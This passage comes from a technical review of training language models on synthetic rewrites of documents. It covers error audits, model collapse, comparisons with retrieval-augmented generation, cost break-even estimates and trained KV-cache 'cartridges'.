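Errors also matter less when the aim is to teach a skill. Yang's thesis describes a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 difficult questions with step-by-step reasoning from a Google model. About half of the training answers were wrong, yet the model's score on a hard math competition rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Yang concludes that the model learned patterns of reasoning rather than the answers. Wrong answers have no such benefit when the goal is to teach facts.

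### Harder documents and filters

Yang and colleagues attribute EntiGraph's low error rate partly to the QuALITY articles being easy for GPT-4 to understand. They warn that a complex research paper might lead to more fabricated content, but they report no audit of the text generated from the more technical Coursera lectures.

*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a collection of rewritten medical text for pretraining and audits 501 source passages and their rewrites, drawn equally from web pages, PDF files and wiki pages. A language model checked the rewrites for invented facts, altered negations and changed clinical relationships. The researchers then read every pair it had flagged for invented facts and found that most of the flags were correct. Because they read only the flagged pairs, they could identify false alarms but not any inventions the model had missed.

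The generator repeatedly made two kinds of error. When a passage had little usable content, it sometimes made up a fluent clinical story. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and once reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline. Similar errors would be serious in a legal contract or a maintenance manual, where losing an "unless" can reverse an instruction. Comparing the embeddings of the source and the rewrite would rarely catch them.

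The most common safeguard is to tell the generator to keep strictly to the source text, as all of SPA's prompts do. Lin and colleagues' paraphrasing prompt similarly forbids additional material. Active Reading's second prompt has no such rule, even for strategies that call for outside associations, so an audit of the text it produces would be particularly useful.

A separate check can remove errors after generation. Suppose 5% of statements are wrong, and a checker catches 80% of those while also discarding 5% of the correct ones. The error rate among the statements that remain is

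$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.95} \approx 1.1\%.$$

This looks like a large improvement, but the errors that survive may be the most harmful. A checker that is the same model as the generator may misread the source in the same way and approve the same mistake every time. A different model would be a better checker, and ordinary software can confirm that every number and name in a rewrite also appears in the source. Based on the medical audit, it may be better to leave out passages with too little content before generation starts. Checking should help more with sources that generators often misread than it did for AFCS, whose extracted facts were mostly correct before checking.

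### Pretraining on a model's own text

The experiments with same-size generators still use models that other people trained on enormous amounts of text. Yang's thesis sets a stricter test with synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in which the generator learns only from the documents available to the target model. It has three steps:

1. Software finds pairs of similar documents in the pretraining data by comparing their embeddings.
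2. A model already pretrained on this data trains further to write the second document of a pair when given the first. For a pair $(d_1, d_2)$, training raises $\log p_\theta(d_2 \mid d_1)$.
3. The resulting generator receives real documents and writes a new, related document for each. A fresh model then trains on the real and synthetic documents together.

The comparison model used the same amount of compute but was trained only on the real documents, repeated 20 times in all. Another model, which had access to far more real documents, gives an idea of the best possible result. The table shows average accuracy on six question sets and the share of synthetic documents in which an automated check found factual errors.

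| Target model and training tokens | Repeated documents | Gain from synthetic documents | Gain from more real documents | Synthetic documents with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.66% | 2.32 points | 5.54 points | 15.1% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.35% | 0.84 points | 1.73 points | 8.7% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.29% | 1.32 points | 2.26 points | 6.5% |

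A model can evidently improve a little on text produced without help from a stronger model. The generator's error rate also fell as its size and training data increased, though it stayed well above the 1.8% found in real documents. These rates count whole documents that contradict known facts, so they aren't comparable with EntiGraph's. If each of 20 factual sentences independently had a 5.6% chance of being unsupported, a document would contain at least one such sentence 68% of the time.

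On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the 6-billion-parameter model gained 0.49 points from synthetic documents and 3.19 from more real ones. This makes sense, because a generator trained only on the original documents can't supply facts they lack.

It also has no instruction to preserve the facts they contain. One real document, a forum post about San Diego coffee houses, praises Caffe Calabria and complains that the staff at Café Lestat can't make a good espresso. A synthetic document based on it calls Café Lestat "by far" the standout and its baristas amazing. Such text may teach a model how people write about coffee, but it would teach the contents of that post poorly.

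### Model collapse

Model collapse is a decline in quality that can occur when each generation of models trains on text written by the one before. Rare details disappear first, and errors build up. Critics of synthetic training text often raise it, but whether it applies depends on the generator's input.

Suppose a detail survives each rewrite with probability $q$, and each rewrite has a chance $e$ of getting it wrong. If every rewrite starts from the previous one, then after $g$ rewrites the chances that the detail is still there and that it has been corrupted are

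$$q^g \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-(1-e)^g,$$

with corruption considered separately from omission. With $q = 0.9$ and $e = 0.05$, ten rewrites in a row leave the detail in place only 35% of the time and carry a 40% chance of corrupting it. If all ten start from the original document, each still has a 90% chance of keeping the detail and a 5% chance of getting it wrong. A mistake in one doesn't spread to the next.

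EntiGraph, SPA and Active Reading all generate text from the original documents, so the argument about successive generations doesn't apply to a single round of any of them. This holds even if the originals are left out of the training mix, as they were for EntiGraph, whose target model trained on synthetic documents and general web text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining keeps real documents in the mix, and they made up 62.5% of the tokens in its smallest run. The coffee example shows that a generator given a real document can still depart from it if nothing makes it stick to the text.

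Even with the source in every prompt, the generator can omit the same detail or make the same misreading each time. The synthetic text can also be repetitive, as SEAL's was. These problems can arise in one round.

Text can also go through successive rewrites by accident. Yang and colleagues have published their EntiGraph corpus, and Lin and colleagues have released a trillion tokens of text based on Wikipedia. A developer who paraphrased either collection without consulting the original sources would pass on its errors and add new ones.

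## Trained-in knowledge compared with supplying the document

A company with a few hundred manuals can train a model on them, or it can use a search system that finds the relevant pages when someone asks a question and puts them in the prompt. Training is worthwhile only if it gives better answers, costs less, or does something that search can't.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) needs some preparation. Software cuts the documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector that represents its meaning. The same model turns each incoming question $q$ into a vector, and the software selects the $K$ chunks whose vectors have the largest dot products with it. If $\|$ joins two texts end to end, the language model receives the prompt

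$$\tilde{q} = b_1 \,\|\, b_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, b_K \,\|\, q.$$

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that compares each chunk with the question more carefully. The pipeline in *Synthetic Mixed Training* fetches 128 chunks and keeps the best eight.

The search can miss information needed to answer the question. According to *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), splitting documents into chunks scatters the evidence, so the top few chunks may not contain all of it. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) adds that a model may not recognize that it needs outside information, and may then answer confidently from partial knowledge. That objection applies to systems in which the model decides whether to search, but the pipeline above searches for every question.

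### Remembering compared with reading

In the table, a search system supplied the text for QuALITY and the recent-news questions. For the other tests, the researchers supplied the right document.

| Test and target model | Untrained, no document | Trained, no document | Untrained, with document | Trained, with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Llama 3 8B (EntiGraph) | 39.49% | 56.22% | 60.35% | 62.60% |
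| SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B (SPA) | 31.31% | 91.27% | 91.38% | – |
| SimpleWikiQA, Llama 3.1 8B (Active Reading) | 7.42% | 66.25% | 65.85% | – |
| FinanceBench, Llama 3.1 8B (Active Reading) | 6.00% | 26.83% | 44.36% | – |
| Recent news, Mistral 7B (paraphrases) | 48.1% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |

On QuALITY, EntiGraph training alone brought 80% of the gain from RAG, but RAG itself did poorly there, and search had little to do with it. Yang and colleagues' pipeline put at least one chunk of the right article in the prompt for 99.63% of questions, and Llama 3 8B still got 40% of them wrong. Some prompts may have held the wrong part of the article, but most of the shortfall is probably due to Llama's poor reading comprehension, since GPT-4 scored 86.09% with the whole article. EntiGraph training closed only 36% of the gap between Llama's original score and GPT-4's.

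The tie on SimpleWikiQA has the same weakness. The 8-billion-parameter model that received the right page was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. A 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model scored 90.55% with the same pages, so the pages contain the answers to at least nine in ten questions, and the small model often failed to use them. Active Reading enabled a small model to answer from memory about as well as it did with the page, which it used poorly. Lin and colleagues conclude that a substantial gap remains between closed-book answers and a good RAG system.

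SQuAD comes closer to a real tie, because 91.38% leaves little room for better reading, though it took an expansion factor of about 4,000.

Comparing both methods on the same small model is scientifically fair, but developers can also choose which model to use. Training requires access to a model's weights and enough hardware to update them, whereas a document can go into the prompt of the strongest model available. For many users, the relevant comparison is therefore between a trained 8-billion-parameter model and the strongest available model with the document in its prompt.

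### Questions that need calculation

On FinanceBench, the model scored 18.5 points lower on information extraction when it relied on training than when it was given the document, and 17.5 points lower on the full set. These gaps are similar in size but mean different things. If extraction questions make up a third of the set, the scores imply that the model answered about 24% of the remaining questions correctly with the document and 7% from memory.

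A calculation often needs several exact figures. If a model gets each one right with probability $r$, independently of the others, it gets all $k$ of them right with probability $r^k$. At the extraction scores of 66% from memory and 85% with the document, it would get all three figures for a three-figure question right 29% of the time from memory and 61% of the time with the document. When working from memory, the model also has to select which figures to recall, while a table in the prompt lists the available figures with their row labels.

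Training compares more favorably with RAG in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, where the target models beat RAG in five of six comparisons. These models were trained on equal amounts of synthetic QA with explanations and Active Reading documents, with each document written with a particular question in mind.

| Test | Target model | Trained, no document | Untrained, with RAG | Trained, with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
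| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth (medical records) | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth (medical records) | Qwen3 8B | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

Most of the five wins are too small to distinguish from ties. FinanceBench had only 150 questions, which gives a standard error of about four points, and LongHealth had 400. Only Llama's lead on QuALITY is clearly too large to be chance. The FinanceBench result doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' result, because the search system had to find the right chunks among 1,367 long documents, and some of RAG's errors were probably search errors.

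Larger models seem to need less synthetic text to match RAG. On QuALITY, the estimated amount falls from 813 times the size of the source at 1.7 billion parameters to 102 times at 14 billion. These figures are extrapolations, since the runs in that comparison used at most about 50 times the source.

### Using both

With RAG, the trained model outscored the untrained one in all six of these comparisons, by 5.9 points on average. Yang and colleagues saw a smaller gain of 2.25 points. The trained model may fill in what the retrieved chunks leave out.

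The trained model may also be better at answering questions. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, adding synthetic QA about medical records to documents about the QuALITY stories raised accuracy on QuALITY, so some of what a model learns from the QA carries over to unrelated subjects. The untrained model in the RAG condition had no QA practice, so training it on synthetic QA about unrelated documents would be a useful control here too.

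Combining training with RAG doesn't always help. In the recent-news experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, all three models did worse with RAG after training than before. Llama 2 7B's score with RAG fell from 58.5% to 52.0% after training on paraphrases, and to 32.6% after training on the original articles alone. Training apparently damaged the models' ability to use a passage in the prompt. The later experiments mixed general text into the training data, which may have prevented this.

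### The cost per question

RAG adds text to every prompt, while training costs a lot once. Let $C_{\text{gen}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ be the costs of generation and training, $T$ the extra prompt tokens per question, $p$ the price per token, and $h$ the extra cost per question of hosting a custom model. Training pays for itself after

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{train}}}{pT - h}$$

questions, or never if $h$ is at least $pT$.

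For a corpus the size of QuALITY, the EntiGraph training run took 328 H100-hours, or about $980 at an assumed $3 an hour. Generating 455 million tokens with gpt-oss-120b would cost about $730, for a total of about $1,710. The generation estimate assumes $0.20 per million input tokens, $0.60 per million output tokens, and a 5,000-token article in the prompt for every 1,000 tokens written. Embedding the whole corpus for search costs less than three cents at the $0.02 per million tokens reported in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026).

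The same study measured about 8,400 input tokens per question for RAG, and its figures for the cheaper of two models imply a price of about $0.20 per million. The retrieved text then costs $0.0017 per question. Even with no extra hosting cost, training breaks even only after

$$N^* = \frac{1{,}710}{0.0017} \approx 1 \text{ million questions}.$$

Hosting the custom model can add much more to the cost. An H100 that runs only that model costs $72 a day, as much as supplying retrieved text for about 43,000 questions.

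*Synthetic Mixed Training* gives a far lower estimate of 18.5 H100-hours for generating 700 million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model and training on them. That estimate assumes chips running at their theoretical peak and counts only one of the two training passes over the text. Even with that estimate, the break-even point would be about 33,000 questions.

Training is more competitive against methods that put more text in the prompt. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, long-context prompts averaged 248,000 tokens and cost about five cents each. A source corpus of that length needs about a fifth as much synthetic text as QuALITY, so training would recover its cost after about 6,600 questions. Agents that explore files over several steps also use many tokens. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) measured at least 226,000 tokens per question for such an agent and 5,800 for keyword search.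 Over 500 questions, the agent scored 77.4 and keyword search scored 74.7.

Providers often charge less for text that repeats from one prompt to the next (cached text), which raises the break-even point again. Another one-time step, extracting the facts and keeping them as text, is also cheaper. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) studied a system that does this for long conversations, and the system became cheaper than a long cached prompt after 9 to 13 turns.

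Accuracy usually matters more than any of these token costs. In *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) calculated the expected cost of getting a question answered at BMW as

$$\frac{G + V + H(1-R)(1-S)}{1 - R(1-S)},$$

where $G$ is the cost of running the model, $V$ the cost of checking its answer, $H$ the cost of a person answering instead, $R$ the chance that the user retries after a wrong answer, and $S$ the model's accuracy. They set $V$ at $0.10 and $H$ at $1. If users never retry, each percentage point of accuracy is worth a cent, about six times the cost of the retrieved text in the example above.

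RAG consistently beat fine-tuning in these tests and had the lowest total cost, despite having the most expensive prompts. However, the fine-tuning used relatively little synthetic data. By the reported token counts, the synthetic QA was about twice as long as the car manuals and only about a third as long as the vehicle-quality reports. The result is a good guide to ordinary company fine-tuning, but the tests didn't include synthetic corpora hundreds of times larger than their sources.

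### A small trained memory for each document

Synthetic study text can also be used to train a KV cache instead of the model's weights. The KV cache holds vectors, called keys and values, that a model stores for every token in a prompt and uses when predicting later tokens. For a 128,000-token prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs an 84 GB cache. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a much smaller cache to replace the one that the document would produce.

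The model first writes questions and answers about chunks of the text. Training then adjusts the small cache $Z$ to minimize

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid c, x_{<t}) \,\big\|\, P_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big),$$

where $c$ is the chunk, $x$ is the synthetic conversation about it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The model with the cache thus learns to predict what the same model would predict with the chunk in its prompt.

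The caches matched the quality of having the full text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory on average. Training a cache for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100s. A cache trained on the document's own words memorized the document almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of questions, much like the model trained on invented biographies. Storing the text in LoRA matrices instead damaged general knowledge more. As the matrices grew, the model's MMLU score fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, while larger caches lowered it by only 0.4 points.

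*Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) trained a separate cache for every document. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy when given either the right document or the right cache.

| Test | No document | Full document | Cache half its length | One-twentieth | One-hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 43.6% | 82.5% | 78.6% | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| LongHealth | 37.5% | 87.4% | 81.1% | 78.9% | 77.3% |
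| TechQA (IT support) | 21.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| FinQA (financial calculation) | 2.9% | 66.8% | 62.7% | 45.0% | 23.0% |

Performance on calculation again drops most when the model doesn't have the exact text. The QuALITY scores fall surprisingly little, but Hardalov and colleagues suspect the model had already seen some of these texts in pretraining.

In real use, a search has to choose which caches to use. On LongHealth, this combined system matched the best ordinary RAG score of 75.4% with 2,673 prompt tokens instead of 9,860. Ordinary RAG was better on FinQA and slightly better on TechQA. The caches also have to be trained together. With 20 separately trained caches in the prompt, accuracy was 26.0%, compared with 77.8% after joint training. Eyuboglu and colleagues had combined separately trained caches successfully, but only two at a time.

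### Updating, deletion and sources

If a new edition of the Skerrow pamphlet corrects the year of electrification from 1962 to 1963, a RAG system needs a new vector for one chunk. A trained model may have learned "1962" from thousands of synthetic texts, and further training on the correction could leave it giving either year or make it forget other facts. *RING* (2026), which tries to build the search step into the model's weights, identifies forgetting as the main weakness of continual training on new documents.

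The safest way to update the model is to remove every synthetic text based on the old edition, generate replacements, and train again from the original model. The developer can reuse the rest of the synthetic corpus but has to pay for training each time. If a company updates its system every seven days, as Sturm and colleagues assume, it would have to answer almost 600,000 questions a week to recover the $980 training cost alone through savings over RAG.

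Removing a document from a search index keeps it out of all later prompts, but removing a fact from a model's weights with certainty requires retraining the model without it. An index can also hide a document from some users, whereas all users of a trained model get answers from the same weights.

Separate memories make this easier because a developer can delete one document's cache, or its LoRA module in parametric RAG, an approach that *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) develops further. When Hardalov and colleagues left out a patient's cache, accuracy on questions about that patient fell to between 27% and 31%, below the 37.5% the model scored with no caches, so the other caches evidently didn't contain the missing record. But nobody can read a cache to check what it holds, and Hardalov and colleagues warn that private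 details in one may be hard to find or redact.

RAG can also show users the passage behind an answer. A trained model can at best name the document, and only if the synthetic text named it. *Synthetic Mixed Training* found that leaving out details such as the title or company name lowered accuracy, which is a second reason to include them. The model can still name the wrong document, or name the right one for a claim that the generator invented. Checking the claim requires searching the originals, so a company that needs citations has to maintain an index anyway.
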